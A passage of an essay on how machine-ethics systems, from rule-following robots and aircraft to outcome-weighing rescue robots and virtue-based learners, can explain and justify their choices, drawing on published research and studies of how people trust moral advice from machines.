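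The passenger can then ask for an explanation, which has two tiers. One lists the facts, norms and violations for each action. The other shows why the reasons for going east were overridden. It traces the obligation to seek safety back to the emergency, and the emergency back to the hurricane, then gives the ranking of the two values. The program assembles this trace from English sentences that the programmer attached to the rules.

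In 100 test runs, the taxi delivered its passenger 98 percent of the time without the module and 55 percent with it, partly because following the norms kept it waiting so long in safe places. With the module, failures to head for safety fell from an average of 7.0 per run to zero.

Counting violations is a weak point in the design, because the count depends on how finely the designer divides the norms. The full set of norms includes a permission that suspends the duty to be at the destination in an emergency, but Neufeld and van Berkel set it aside for this example. Without it, if the designer added just one more norm of Duty, such as going in the direction the passenger asks, driving west would violate four norms and driving east three. The taxi would then drive east through the hurricane even though Safety ranks above Duty, because that ranking only breaks ties. VEL's priorities prevent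 this, because no number of lesser violations can outweigh a greater one.

The trace is a faithful account when the module leaves the taxi only one option. If it leaves several, the learned system picks among them by expected reward, which the trace doesn't cover. The module can also penalise violations during training and leave the choice of action free. Its trace would then show which norms an action kept or broke, but not why the system chose it.

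Learned systems sometimes violate a norm now to avoid more violations later, and Neufeld and van Berkel leave explaining this to future work. The shopping robot's method can already handle such cases because it compares whole courses of action, but it works only when the robot's world is fully known.

### Citing a rule and showing that a norm applies

The papers on the shopping robot and the taxi call the rules on each machine's list "norms", but a list can include rules that no community expects anyone to follow. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes how the owner can change the shopping robot's rules by talking to it. If the owner says "You must not leave the store", the robot adds this to its list. Asked afterwards which rules it broke, it includes having left the store. This is a rule but not a norm, because no community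 expects shoppers never to leave a store.

The owner can also delete a prohibition by saying "you may", and new rules take priority over old ones by default. An owner who wanted stolen goods might delete the theft rule, and the robot could then truthfully report that it had no rule against stealing. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users remove norms and perhaps making some moral norms impossible to remove.

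Rules are easier to check than norms. If the hospital robot says it stopped because of a written rule about people on the floor, the waiting patient can ask to see the rule and compare it with the robot's log. The shopping robot's program computes the smallest set of facts that proves a violation. For a theft, those facts are that at some step the robot had left the shop, was holding the object and had not bought it.

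Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, give a procedure that determines whether an agent has a particular obligation, given a list of facts and duties. It outputs a proof if the agent has the obligation, and otherwise a counter-model, which is a possible situation where all the listed facts and duties hold but the obligation does not. Other people can inspect either one. Lyon and van Berkel note that "justification" in AI, unlike in ethics, commonly means laying out the reasoning behind each step. A proof that the hospital robot's rule required it to stop is a justification only in the AI sense, because the rule itself might be bad.

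A robot that cites a norm must also support the claims that the community holds the norm and that it applies in this setting. The first claim is hard to support because, as Malle and colleagues point out, watching what people do doesn't by itself show what they demand of each other. Prohibitions are even harder to observe, because people who obey them usually do nothing visible. People may also keep demanding a behaviour after most of them have stopped doing it.

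A robot would therefore have to ask people what they expect, or rely on designers who had asked. People's answers may differ. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, the most common norm had a prevalence of 94 percent and the eighth most common 21 percent. Norms also vary in strength, from what people frown upon to what they forbid. The hospital robot would give a false account, even if stopping was right, if it said that everyone requires passers-by to stop when the staff merely think it would be nice.

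To show that the norm applies, the robot has to identify the setting from features such as the place, the time, the event and people's roles. Malle and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. The robot could first work out what kind of situation it is in and then activate the norms for it, or it could let individual features, such as a person on the floor, activate norms directly. The choice affects the explanation the robot can give. If it stops for a physiotherapy patient exercising on the floor, a robot that classifies the situation first can report that it mistook an exercise session for an emergency, while one that responds directly to features can report only that it saw a person on the floor.

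The taxi's constitutive norms let it show why a hurricane counts as an emergency, and a passenger who thinks the shelter is unsafe can see which step to dispute. But the user supplies all the norms, and nothing in the system shows that anyone else holds them. The trace can therefore show that a norm applies, given the user's list, but not that it is really a norm.

Someone who challenges a rule can take the matter up with whoever wrote or approved it.

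### The aircraft that must land somewhere

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes a program they designed for unmanned civilian aircraft. The aircraft normally follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, the regulations that pilots follow. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan fails, it requests new ones, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. People have ranked these concerns by how serious a violation would be. The program resembles the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for military robots, but it allows an unethical plan if every other plan is worse.

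In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel, cannot find a safe landing site and receives three options. A higher number means a more serious concern.

| Landing site | Concerns it violates |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | people (5), low-flying rule (2) |
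| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

The program compares the most serious violations first, which rules out the field with people in it. The other two sites tie at rank 4, but the field with power lines also violates a concern of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road. The program checks only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly, so one person in a field counts the same as a crowd.

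The researchers used model checking, in which a program examines every state a system can reach, to prove that the aircraft follows its ranking. In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on and may or may not respond to evasive manoeuvres. They proved that whenever the chosen plan violates a concern, every plan not yet tried violates one at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. For the emergency landing, they checked the aircraft's choice for every combination of available sites, this time including an empty field, and confirmed that it lands on a road only if there is no empty field.

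These proofs cover a system's decisions, not their outcomes. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) state the guarantee that the system will choose the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Fisher likewise said in a 2015 talk that verifying the decision-making program shows what the system tries to do and why, not what it does. If the aircraft's camera misses a cyclist on the road, the proof still holds, but the cyclist is owed an account of what caused the camera to fail.

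Suppose the camera works and the landing damages the road. If the road's owner asks why the aircraft landed there, it can report that every other site was worse according to its ranking. The proof rules out the possibility that it misapplied the ranking. If the owner then asks why infrastructure ranks below people but above the aircraft itself, the aircraft cannot justify that order, because it did not choose it. Dennis and colleagues say that the program is autonomous in its choice of actions but not in its choice of concerns or policy. The people who set or approved the ranking have to justify it.

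In aviation, these people may include a regulator. Dennis and colleagues developed the proofs partly as evidence for certification, in which bodies such as the US Federal Aviation Administration decide whether an aircraft may fly. A regulator who accepts the ranking needs an advance justification, which defends a system's general policy before anyone uses it. This justification has to cover every landing the ranking could produce.

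Dennis, in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, says that stakeholders can in theory approve a system's rules or utilities as capturing their values. Some projects have stakeholders argue about the values first. But people can approve a set of values without seeing what it implies. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an example from their own work, a smart home that was supposed to get people out if there was a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, which forbids, among other things, using a bad effect as a means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the program counted the lights as a bad effect used as a means to a good one and ruled out the evacuation.

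The house could have faithfully explained leaving people in a burning building by citing a respected principle and values that anyone might have approved. Philosophers who deny that morality can be written as rules would probably expect surprises like this. The designers had not noticed the problem, and when they did, they could not at first agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a consequence of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape.

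They conclude that even with sign-off, someone must still verify both that the program applies its theory correctly and that the designers chose the right rules. In an earlier project, researchers verified the first by proving that a robot would violate the third of Asimov's laws, which tells robots to protect themselves, only if every other option violated the first or second. This did not show that Asimov's laws were what anyone wanted. Designers can test their choice of rules with scenarios whose correct answer is clear, such as a fire, when the house should always evacuate people, by day or by night.

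Anyone who approves a ranking should therefore be able to say which scenarios they tested and why they found the ranking reasonable. This will not always be enough for the aircraft. Its ethical program takes over only when no ordinary plan is left, so the people who approved it will sometimes have to defend a choice that none of their scenarios covered.

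## How does a machine that weighs outcomes account for what it did?

The shopping robot could compare what it did with an alternative only because every action in its world had one certain result. Most choices with lives at stake have uncertain results. A machine that weighs outcomes handles such choices better because it assigns a probability and a utility to each possible outcome. It can therefore report exactly why it ranked one option above another, but it cannot explain why anyone should accept that ranking.

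### One person or two

Suppose a rescue robot enters a flooded building with time for a single trip, and whoever it leaves behind will drown. It can reach one person in the east wing, who would then have a 0.9 chance of surviving, or two people in the west wing, who would have a 0.4 chance each. Its designers gave each survivor a utility of 1 and each death a utility of 0. The probability-weighted total that the robot compares for each act is called the act's expected utility:

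$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Here $a$ is the act and $o$ stands for each outcome in turn. Going east has an expected utility of 0.9 and going west has 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the robot goes east. It would go west if the two people in the west wing each had a chance above 0.45. At 0.5 each, for example, going west would have an expected utility of 1.0.

When a relative of the two people in the west wing asks why the robot went east, it can answer that it expected to save 0.9 lives there and 0.8 in the west wing. This fully explains the choice, because the robot always takes the larger total and considered nothing else about the three people. If the relative asks where the 0.4 chance of saving each of the two came from, the robot can cite its water-level sensor and a table of survival times.

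The relative still has no reason to think that going east was right. The answer takes for granted that a rescuer should maximise the expected number of survivors, and other aims are possible. If the two people's chances are independent of each other, the options look like this:

| Option | Expected survivors | Chance that at least one person survives |
|---|---|---|
| East wing, one person at 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% |
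| West wing, two people at 0.4 each | 0.8 | 64% |
| West wing, two people at 0.5 each | 1.0 | 75% |

Someone who mainly wants to avoid losing everybody would go east even when the pair's chances are 0.5 each. Designers could build in this preference by counting a second survivor as half. Going west would then score 0.875, and the robot would stay with the person in the east wing. But the relative could fairly ask why one of the two people counts for half. Some philosophers object to adding up survivors at all and think each person should get some chance of rescue, perhaps by drawing lots.

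The robot can't settle any of this, because it has only the utilities its designers gave it. Whoever chose or approved those figures has to defend them, as with the aircraft's ranking of ethical concerns or a driverless car's weighing of risks. The relative may also doubt the probabilities. If each person in the west wing had a 0.46 chance, the robot went the wrong way by its own standard.

Suppose the person in the east wing dies after all. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) distinguishes two consequentialist tests that give different verdicts in such cases. One judges a decision by the utility the agent expected, given its beliefs, and the other by the actual consequences. The robot passes the first test, but whether it passes the second depends on whether the people in the west wing would have lived. A grieving relative will probably be thinking of the actual outcome,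 so the account should make clear that the robot's figures describe what it believed beforehand.

### Extracting reasons from a verdict

Real decisions involve many more facts than this, and an account that lists them all is no use. An early attempt to pick out the facts that matter used HERA, the Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent, a software library that checks whether an act is permissible under a given moral principle. Lindner and Möllney added a program that finds the reasons for a verdict in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019).

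HERA works from a model of the situation that lists the available acts, what each one causes, what the agent intends, and a number for how good or bad each act and consequence is. A principle is a logical formula about the model, and an act is permissible if the formula is true.

In Lindner and Möllney's example, a runaway trolley is about to kill person 1. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it, but it will then kill person 2. Each death has a utility of −1, each survival +1, and the acts themselves 0. The do-no-harm principle permits an act only if it causes nothing bad. It forbids pulling the lever, because person 2 would otherwise have lived. It permits refraining, because in this model refraining causes nothing. HERA can give three kinds of reason for permitting it:

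- A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict. One example is that refraining does not cause person 1's death and that person 2's survival is not bad.
- A necessary reason is a fact without which the verdict would have been the opposite. If refraining had caused person 1's death, it would have been impermissible.
- A necessary part of a sufficient reason gives the shortest answer, which is that refraining is permissible because it does not cause person 1's death.

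HERA can't always give the short answer. If pulling the lever killed two people, either death alone would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be a necessary reason. HERA can also be slow, and took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to explain a verdict under the principle of double effect.

HERA can also apply utilitarianism, but Lindner and Möllney did not work through the reasons it would produce. Under a utilitarian principle, an act is permissible if no alternative has a better outcome. To defend an act, the program would therefore have to show that its outcome was at least as good as that of every alternative, but one better alternative would be enough to condemn it. The rescue robot had only two options, so its sufficient and necessary reasons would both be that 0.9 is at least as much as 0.8, which the relative has already been told.

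The values that modellers assign to acts can also determine the verdict under principles that are not about outcomes. HERA's deontological principle permits any act that is not bad in itself. It permits pulling the lever because the modellers gave pulling a value of 0, so a robot that says "pulling the lever is not bad in itself" is reporting their opinion. Lindner and Möllney note that, according to many textbooks, deontology forbids pulling the lever, and that a negative value would produce this verdict.

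### What people learn from the reasons

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) extends this method from single acts to whole plans. Users can ask the system contrastive questions, and it answers by making a new plan that includes the user's alternative and comparing the two plans under a principle the user selects. In one example, five people are on the main track and one is on the side track, and a railway conductor asks why the system would not pull the lever. Under the do-no-harm principle, the system answers that pulling the lever would cause one death, whereas refraining does not cause the other five. When the conductor asks again under utilitarianism, the system answers that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one.

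To test whether such reasons help people understand a robot, the researchers showed participants a robot's verdict on the lever case with a utilitarian, deontological or do-no-harm reason. Half also read about the alternative. Everyone then predicted how the robot would judge a case in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge to his death. The analysis covered 245 people.

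Participants who had read the utilitarian reason thought it more likely than the other participants did that the robot would approve of pushing the man. The robot had approved of pulling the lever whether its reason was utilitarian or deontological, so its verdict alone can't explain why those two groups made different predictions. People evidently used the reason to predict what the robot would do next. Mentioning the alternative made no significant difference. The study covered only one pair of dilemmas. It also measured participants' predictions, not whether they approved of the robot, and a person who learns from a utilitarian reason exactly how a robot trades lives could still reject it.

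Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tried contrastive answers, which explain why one thing was done instead of another, on programs that act on beliefs, goals and preferences. One program, which fetches coffee, gives six reasons when asked why it picked up its own staff card, including that Ann, a colleague, is not in her office and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, it gives only two reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

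Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers and trusted the system more after reading them. This is a little more encouraging than the earlier result, possibly because the contrast shortened Winikoff's answers and lengthened Krarup's. But Winikoff found no clear benefit from giving an explanation over giving none, and in some situations a full explanation did worse than none.

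### The robot that leaves to recharge

Shortening the account does not show that the machine weighed the outcomes correctly. In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) argue that maximising expected utility is not enough, however carefully designers choose the utilities. They imagine a care robot that looks after three hospital patients and has to return to a charging station. One patient needs reanimation immediately. The robot has enough power to attempt it, but not to get back to the station afterwards.

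Suppose the attempt has a 0.5 chance of success. If the robot recharges first, it can expect to attend 1.2 later emergencies, each also with a 0.5 chance of success. Staying then saves an expected 0.5 lives and leaving saves 0.6, so the robot turns round and leaves. Giving each life a higher value would not change the decision, because it raises both totals in proportion.

Baum and colleagues note that at least some ethicists would say the robot must save the patient in front of it. They expect even those who disagree to accept that nobody should build a robot that leaves the patient, because people who saw it leave would not trust it. "We, the people, want hard guarantees," they write, and conclude that explicit moral principles must restrict the calculation. In the simplest version of their framework, the robot rules out the options that the principles forbid, then chooses the one with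 the highest expected utility from the rest. It can then justify staying by naming a principle, which the public can examine before any emergency.

A consequentialist can reply that principles only hide the weighing of outcomes. Whoever wrote "always attempt a reanimation" decided that the patient in the room matters more than those who will need help later, and someone who dies because the robot's battery is flat is also owed a reason. If the problem with leaving a patient is that people lose trust, designers can count that loss as an outcome. Baum and colleagues concede that this might work for a full moral agent that took such effects into account, but they do not think autonomous systems are such agents.

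The framework's own treatment of uncertainty gives the consequentialist more support. The robot often doesn't know whether a patient wants water or is dying, because patients who could state their priority might exaggerate it. It therefore can't tell which principle applies. In the final version of the framework, the robot scores each option by multiplying the probability of each possibility by the importance of the principle that would apply, adding up the results, and then adding the option's expected utility. It chooses the option with the highest total.

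Suppose a robot with a low battery receives a request that has a 5 percent chance of being for reanimation and is otherwise minor. The principle of saving life has an importance of 100, and the principle of recharging when the battery is low and the task is minor has an importance of 10. Answering the request gets 0.05 × 100 = 5 points and recharging gets 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. The robot therefore recharges unless expected utility favours answering by more than 4.5 points, and when it recharges there is a 5 percent chance that it abandons a dying patient.

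Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this version makes strong guarantees practically impossible. They claim only that the robot's behaviour is always "justifiable", because it acts on the best reasons it has and can state them. For especially dangerous systems, such as lethal autonomous weapons, they would let the principles override the calculation completely.

The consequentialist seems right that weighing is unavoidable, but who does it and when still matters. If the robot compares 0.5 with 0.6 during an emergency, the patient can't have known about the comparison in advance or objected to it. A hospital could instead announce that the robot will answer any request with at least a 3 percent chance of being a reanimation, whatever its battery level. This rule makes the trade-off public, and the hospital can defend it to patients beforehand. It is also a hard guarantee, to the extent that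 the robot's estimates are reliable.

Limiting how a machine weighs outcomes doesn't necessarily mean it saves fewer people. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) reports a simulation in which rescue agents had assigned tasks but could also save victims along the way. When crossing hazardous areas carried a penalty, a purely utilitarian agent broke the norm against entering them more often than any other agent. An agent that combined utilities with the norm never broke it and also rescued more victims. A consequentialist could fairly say that the utilitarian agent was just bad at maximising, since keeping out of hazards evidently saved more people. On that view, the norm is a good rule of thumb, still justified by the number of people saved.

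Other researchers have tried to rank moral considerations or to replace the arithmetic used to weigh outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that applies several moral theories in order of rank when outcomes are uncertain. In one case about stealing, the theories include an absolute ban, a ban that allows theft with compensation, and concern for the victim's wellbeing. An account of the planner's decision would have to include the ranking. Planning took longer as the number of moral considerations grew.

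Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, has a robot learn reasons from a "moral judge", which could be a group of stakeholders. If a delivery robot ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and the robot adds this to its list of reasons. Dargasz argues that the robot's actions are justifiable because they conform to obligations it infers from such reasons. But Dargasz also discusses the objection that the approach neglects consequences and their probabilities. This matters in the flooded building, where there are people in the water in both wings, so the robot can't choose which way to go from that reason alone.

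### How people receive outcome-based reasons

Baum and colleagues predicted that people would distrust a robot that weighed lives. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) tested a related question in four studies with 2,604 people in total. Participants read moral dilemmas and then advice from a human or an AI. The advice was either utilitarian, appealing to the greater good, or based on a duty, such as the duty not to kill.

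In the first study, some dilemmas involved killing a person as a means, such as smothering a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. In others the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from several patients towards one. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones who gave the same advice. They trusted utilitarian advisers less when the killing was a means and more when it was a side effect. Much of this pattern reflected participants' own views, since 42 percent favoured the sacrifice as a means and 70 percent as a side effect. Once Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, participants trusted the non-utilitarian advisers more in both kinds of dilemma.

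The second study added dilemmas about whom to help, such as whether a parent should give money to a malaria charity or towards a guide dog for a child at their son's school. Participants again trusted the utilitarian advisers less, but here the difference disappeared after the adjustment for agreement. Beyond disagreeing with the advice, people seem to distrust a willingness to harm someone for the greater good. The rescue robot harms nobody to save others, so these results give little reason to expect that people would distrust it for counting survivors.

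Human advisers also lost more trust than AI advisers when they recommended harm, perhaps because people expect machines to be utilitarian. When participants in the last study compared four unlabelled advisers, 48.5 percent picked the one who always gave utilitarian advice as the most likely to be an AI. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, also found that people trusted human advisers more than AI, but there the gap was larger when the advice was utilitarian. Participants still moved their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological, so people can report low trust in a machine and follow its advice anyway.

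People may be more receptive to a machine that weighs lives when the stakes are high. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao with 447 people in China. Participants first chatted about stress for about six minutes with a bot that was either warm and used emojis or formal and efficient. The bot then gave utilitarian or rule-based advice on a dilemma with or without a risk of death.

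When nobody's life was at risk, participants tended to find the warm bot more trustworthy. In life-or-death cases, they rated the formal bot higher on moral agency and capacity for moral emotion, particularly when its advice was utilitarian, but these ratings are not the same as trust. High stakes can't fully explain why the results differ from Myers and Everett's, whose sacrificial dilemmas were also matters of life and death. The conversation beforehand, the bot's style or the Chinese sample may have contributed.

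In all these experiments, the utilitarian reason came with utilitarian advice, so it is hard to tell whether people disliked the reason or the act. The flooded building would allow a cleaner test. The robot would always go east, but it would tell some participants that it expected to save more lives there and others that it had a duty to help the person it had the best chance of saving.

Participants in Zhang and Zhao's experiment also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the bot when it accepted harm to one person to save several. Zhang told Dolan that participants may have heard concern for saving lives rather than pure calculation. People who heard the rescue robot's answer that way would be mistaken, because the robot counts survivors without caring about them. Lindner and Möllney mention a case from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. It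 would be odd for the visitor to explain that visiting does no harm, since the proper reason is care for the friend. "Visiting you had the highest expected utility" would hardly be a better explanation, but it would accurately describe the reasoning of a machine that weighs outcomes.

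## Can a machine built on virtues justify itself?

Stocker's hospital visitor raises a problem for virtue ethics too, even though the theory has plenty of room for care between friends. The philosopher Simon Keller, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), points out that the friend would be no happier to hear "I came because a virtuous person would" than to hear that the visitor came out of duty. The visitor should be talking about the friend. A good virtue-based explanation may therefore barely mention virtue, which makes it harder to say what a machine built on virtues should report.

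### What a virtuous agent would do

If someone needs help, a utilitarian will say that helping maximises well-being, a deontologist that a moral rule requires it, and a virtue ethicist that it would be kind. Rosalind Hursthouse gave virtue ethics its best-known criterion of right action. An act is right exactly when a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the same situation. The phrase "in character" excludes a good person's lapses.

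Critics object that virtue ethics doesn't tell people what to do. A student choosing between music and engineering gets little help from wondering what Socrates would have studied. Hursthouse replies that every virtue yields an instruction and every vice a prohibition, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is uncharitable". The vices are especially useful because there are so many words for them. The hospital robot could say that it would have been callous to roll past the fallen man. The waiting patient could answer that it was inconsiderate not to send word about the painkillers. "Callous" and "inconsiderate" are both more specific than "wrong", and the patient's complaint suggests that the robot should send word next time.

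The shopping robot's program could prove a theft from a few facts about who held what and who had paid, but no such list of facts settles whether a delay was inconsiderate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many moral theorists once hoped for a code that even a person without virtue could apply correctly. Hursthouse's rules are not such a code, because applying them takes some of the judgement they are meant to guide. That is a problem for a machine, because it starts without any of that judgement.

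### Why virtue resists being written down

McDowell (1979) argues in *Virtue and Reason* that more precise rules would not solve the problem. He describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. Kind people need not think of their acts as kind, since each act may strike them simply as the thing to do. McDowell finds it implausible that any adult moral outlook rests on a principle that people apply without being able to state it, and that a patient observer could write down and use to derive each act. However carefully someone drafts such a code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases, even to an author who hasn't changed their mind. The smart home that kept people inside during a fire is a small example.

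McDowell argues that moral judgement need not be arbitrary just because it lacks a principle. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learning to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that this is going on in the same way. The answers up to 1000 fitted both the teacher's understanding of the instruction and the pupil's, so they could not have shown which one the pupil had. People continue the series alike because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement isn't irrational for depending on it too.

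McDowell then asks what explains a virtuous act. Suppose someone misses a party to comfort a friend. Their concern for friends and the fact that this friend is in trouble make the act intelligible. But they also had reasons to go to the party, so a full explanation must include why they acted on this concern instead. McDowell does not think a fixed ranking of concerns can explain this, because no one could write one in advance for every predicament. His explanation is that the person saw the friend's trouble as the salient fact. For a fully virtuous person, such a fact silences competing reasons rather than outweighing them, so the party no longer counts as a reason at all.

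On this view, to justify an action is to point out features of the case. The hospital robot might say that the man was on the floor, in pain and confused, with nobody else nearby. If the patient was unconvinced, it could describe the scene more fully or explain what compassion is for. McDowell regards these as genuine appeals to reason, although they can't compel agreement as a proof can. If they all fail, the robot can only say "You simply aren't seeing it", and few patients would accept that from a delivery robot.

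The patient probably wouldn't like being told that the man's fall had silenced their pain, either. McDowell's partial answer is that all the relevant facts help determine which one is salient, and only then does the salient fact silence the others. The robot could therefore say that it did consider the pain. But if it can't say whether worse pain would have made a difference, the patient has little reason to believe it.

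A deeper difficulty is that McDowell's argument relies on what people have in common. Patients expect a kind nurse to be kind in new situations partly because they share a human nature and much of a way of life with her. A machine might match people's judgements in every case tested and then diverge, like the pupil after 1000. McDowell accepts that knowledge of a physical mechanism could support predictions about behaviour, and engineers can inspect a machine's workings more freely than a nurse's brain. But people's confidence would then come from the inspection, not from the machine's moral account.

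McDowell's conclusion also leaves room for rules. Even if no code captures a whole moral outlook, one may still be good enough for a robot that carries medicines along six corridors. The argument has more force for a machine that may meet almost any situation.

### Is the justification circular?

Suppose the robot says that stopping was right because a compassionate agent would have stopped. If the patient asks how it knows that, and it answers that compassionate agents do what is right, its reasoning is circular and explains nothing. According to Peped's *Article 2*, a teaching summary, Hursthouse replies to the charge of circularity that the theory defines virtuous people by the virtues, not by their right acts, and defines the virtues as certain character traits.

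On one view, virtues are the traits people need to flourish. What counts as flourishing depends partly on facts about humans as social animals, just as it depends on facts about elephants in the case of elephants. It is much less clear what flourishing would be for a robot, or what courage would be in something without fear. Designers would probably have to choose a machine's traits for their effects on the people around it, which would make the traits look more like tools than virtues.

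The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues instead that people identify good people before they have any criterion of goodness. They admire some of those around them and gradually work out what these exemplars have in common. This avoids the circle, but the justification then rests on admiration, and staff on two wards who admire different nurses may end up with different virtues.

So the charge of circularity fails against the theory, but it does apply to an explanation that only names a trait. If the robot adds that compassion involves noticing and relieving distress, and that the man was in distress, the patient has something to assess. But then the man's distress seems to justify the stop without any appeal to a virtuous agent. Critics make the same point against the criterion itself. Even if virtuous people always acted rightly, an act might be right for some reason other than their choosing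 it.

Calling a robot compassionate does help predict what it will do. It should also stop for a person who falls to the side of its path. But a virtue shows in what someone notices, values, feels and chooses, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reckless to ascribe one after a single act, or even a series of similar acts. Twenty stops for people on the floor would therefore be weak evidence that a robot is compassionate. The evidence would be stronger if the same robot also fetched a nurse for someone crying quietly in a chair. Even that might not satisfy philosophers who argue, mainly about weapons, that no machine can act for the right reasons.

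### Learning from a good nurse

Virtue ethics appeals to some engineers because it treats morality as something an agent learns. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) lists several proposals to combine virtue ethics with neural networks, but also finds virtue hard to capture in computational terms, partly because the theory rests on human ideas of flourishing and emotion, and on culture and tradition.

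Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, formalised one part of the theory, learning from exemplars, in a logic that researchers had already applied to other ethical theories. They describe the result as embryonic. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) presents a simple version of the idea and takes its account of virtue from Zagzebski. In outline, the machine watches other agents and treats one as an exemplar if it repeatedly admires what that agent does. It then looks for a pattern in the exemplar's behaviour across similar situations and adopts the pattern as a trait.

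Suppose a hospital robot of this kind sees an admired nurse tell three patients frankly that their medicine will be late, and generalises that waiting patients should be told about delays. If someone later asks why it interrupted patients to tell them about a delay, it can cite the nurse, the three cases and the generalisation. The listener can then dispute whether the nurse is a good model, or whether this case resembles hers. The shopping robot could report only a priority number in defence of its theft rule.

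But the robot has turned her honesty into a formula, and McDowell thinks nobody can do that. The nurse would not interrupt a man receiving a terminal diagnosis to tell him that his painkillers were late. The robot might, unless it had seen her hold back in a similar situation. Its justification also depends on what makes it admire someone. If the designers define admiration as approval of actions with good consequences, the justification ultimately rests on utilities. If they told the robot to admire this nurse, the hospital has to defend choosing her.

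Jakob Stenseke's artificial virtuous agents, proposed in 2021, represent traits directly, with separate neural networks for virtues such as courage and generosity. Each network responds to a certain kind of situation with a disposition to act. The agent adjusts these dispositions using feedback, which it evaluates against an overall goal that stands in for flourishing. Such an agent could report which trait a situation engaged, how strong the disposition was and what feedback had strengthened it.

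That would be a useful explanation, but "my generosity network produced a high value" is a poor justification. The designers chose the label, and the agent would behave identically if they had called the network "response type 2". A consequentialist could add that an agent which adjusts its habits to serve a numerical goal is just maximising utility indirectly. The word "generosity" is informative only if the agent shows that disposition in varied situations, including some it was not trained on.

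*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes Moor's highest grade of ethical agent as one that can make explicit moral judgements and justify them. According to the paper, only humans have reached this grade. The exemplar learner comes closer to it than Stenseke's agents do, because its account contains claims about people and cases that a listener can reject.

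### Does the vocabulary of character persuade people?

Designers might hope that talk of character will influence people even if the theory behind it is hard to build. Some evidence from humans supports this, since "Don't be a cheater" has deterred cheating better than "Don't cheat". *Robots as Moral Advisors* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such advice also works when a robot gives it.

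Researchers asked 199 people in the United States to roll a virtual die and report the first number. Reports of 1 to 5 earned between 10 and 90 cents, and a 6 earned nothing. The researchers couldn't see the rolls, so anyone could lie. Before rolling, participants watched videos of a small humanoid robot that gave either no advice or one of three kinds. The rule-based advice came from deontology, the identity-based advice from virtue ethics, and the role-based advice from Confucian role ethics, which locates character in relationships such as being a friend, parent or colleague.

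| Advice | What the robot told participants | Claimed 90 cents | Claimed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No moral advice | 18 of 51 (35%) | 5 (10%) |
| Rule | Cheating for a bigger bonus is morally wrong | 20 of 53 (38%) | 3 (6%) |
| Identity | Cheating for a bigger bonus "will make you a cheater" | 23 of 48 (48%) | 2 (4%) |
| Role | A good member of their online work community would not cheat at others' expense | 20 of 47 (43%) | 2 (4%) |

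If everyone had been honest, about 17 percent would have claimed each amount. In every group, more than that claimed the top payout, and no group that received advice differed significantly from the group that received none. The group given identity-based advice had the worst figures, but with about 50 people per group that may be chance.

Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) compared the same kinds of advice in three studies with 1,693 people in total. No advice from the robot deterred cheating, even when the researchers first introduced it as having moral capacity. People who attributed more moral capacity to the robot were more likely to cheat. The researchers explain this as reactance, the urge to resist pressure on one's choices. But the finding is only a correlation, and feeling judged may have led people to credit the robot with more moral capacity.

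The 2021 experiment was an imperfect test of virtue-based advice. Telling people "You will be a cheater" threatens their self-image, whereas McDowell's virtuous person would attend to whoever loses out. The robot had told every group, including the one without advice, that cheating would leave less money for the next participant. The comparison therefore shows the effect of adding a moral label when people already know who will lose money, and that effect seems very small.

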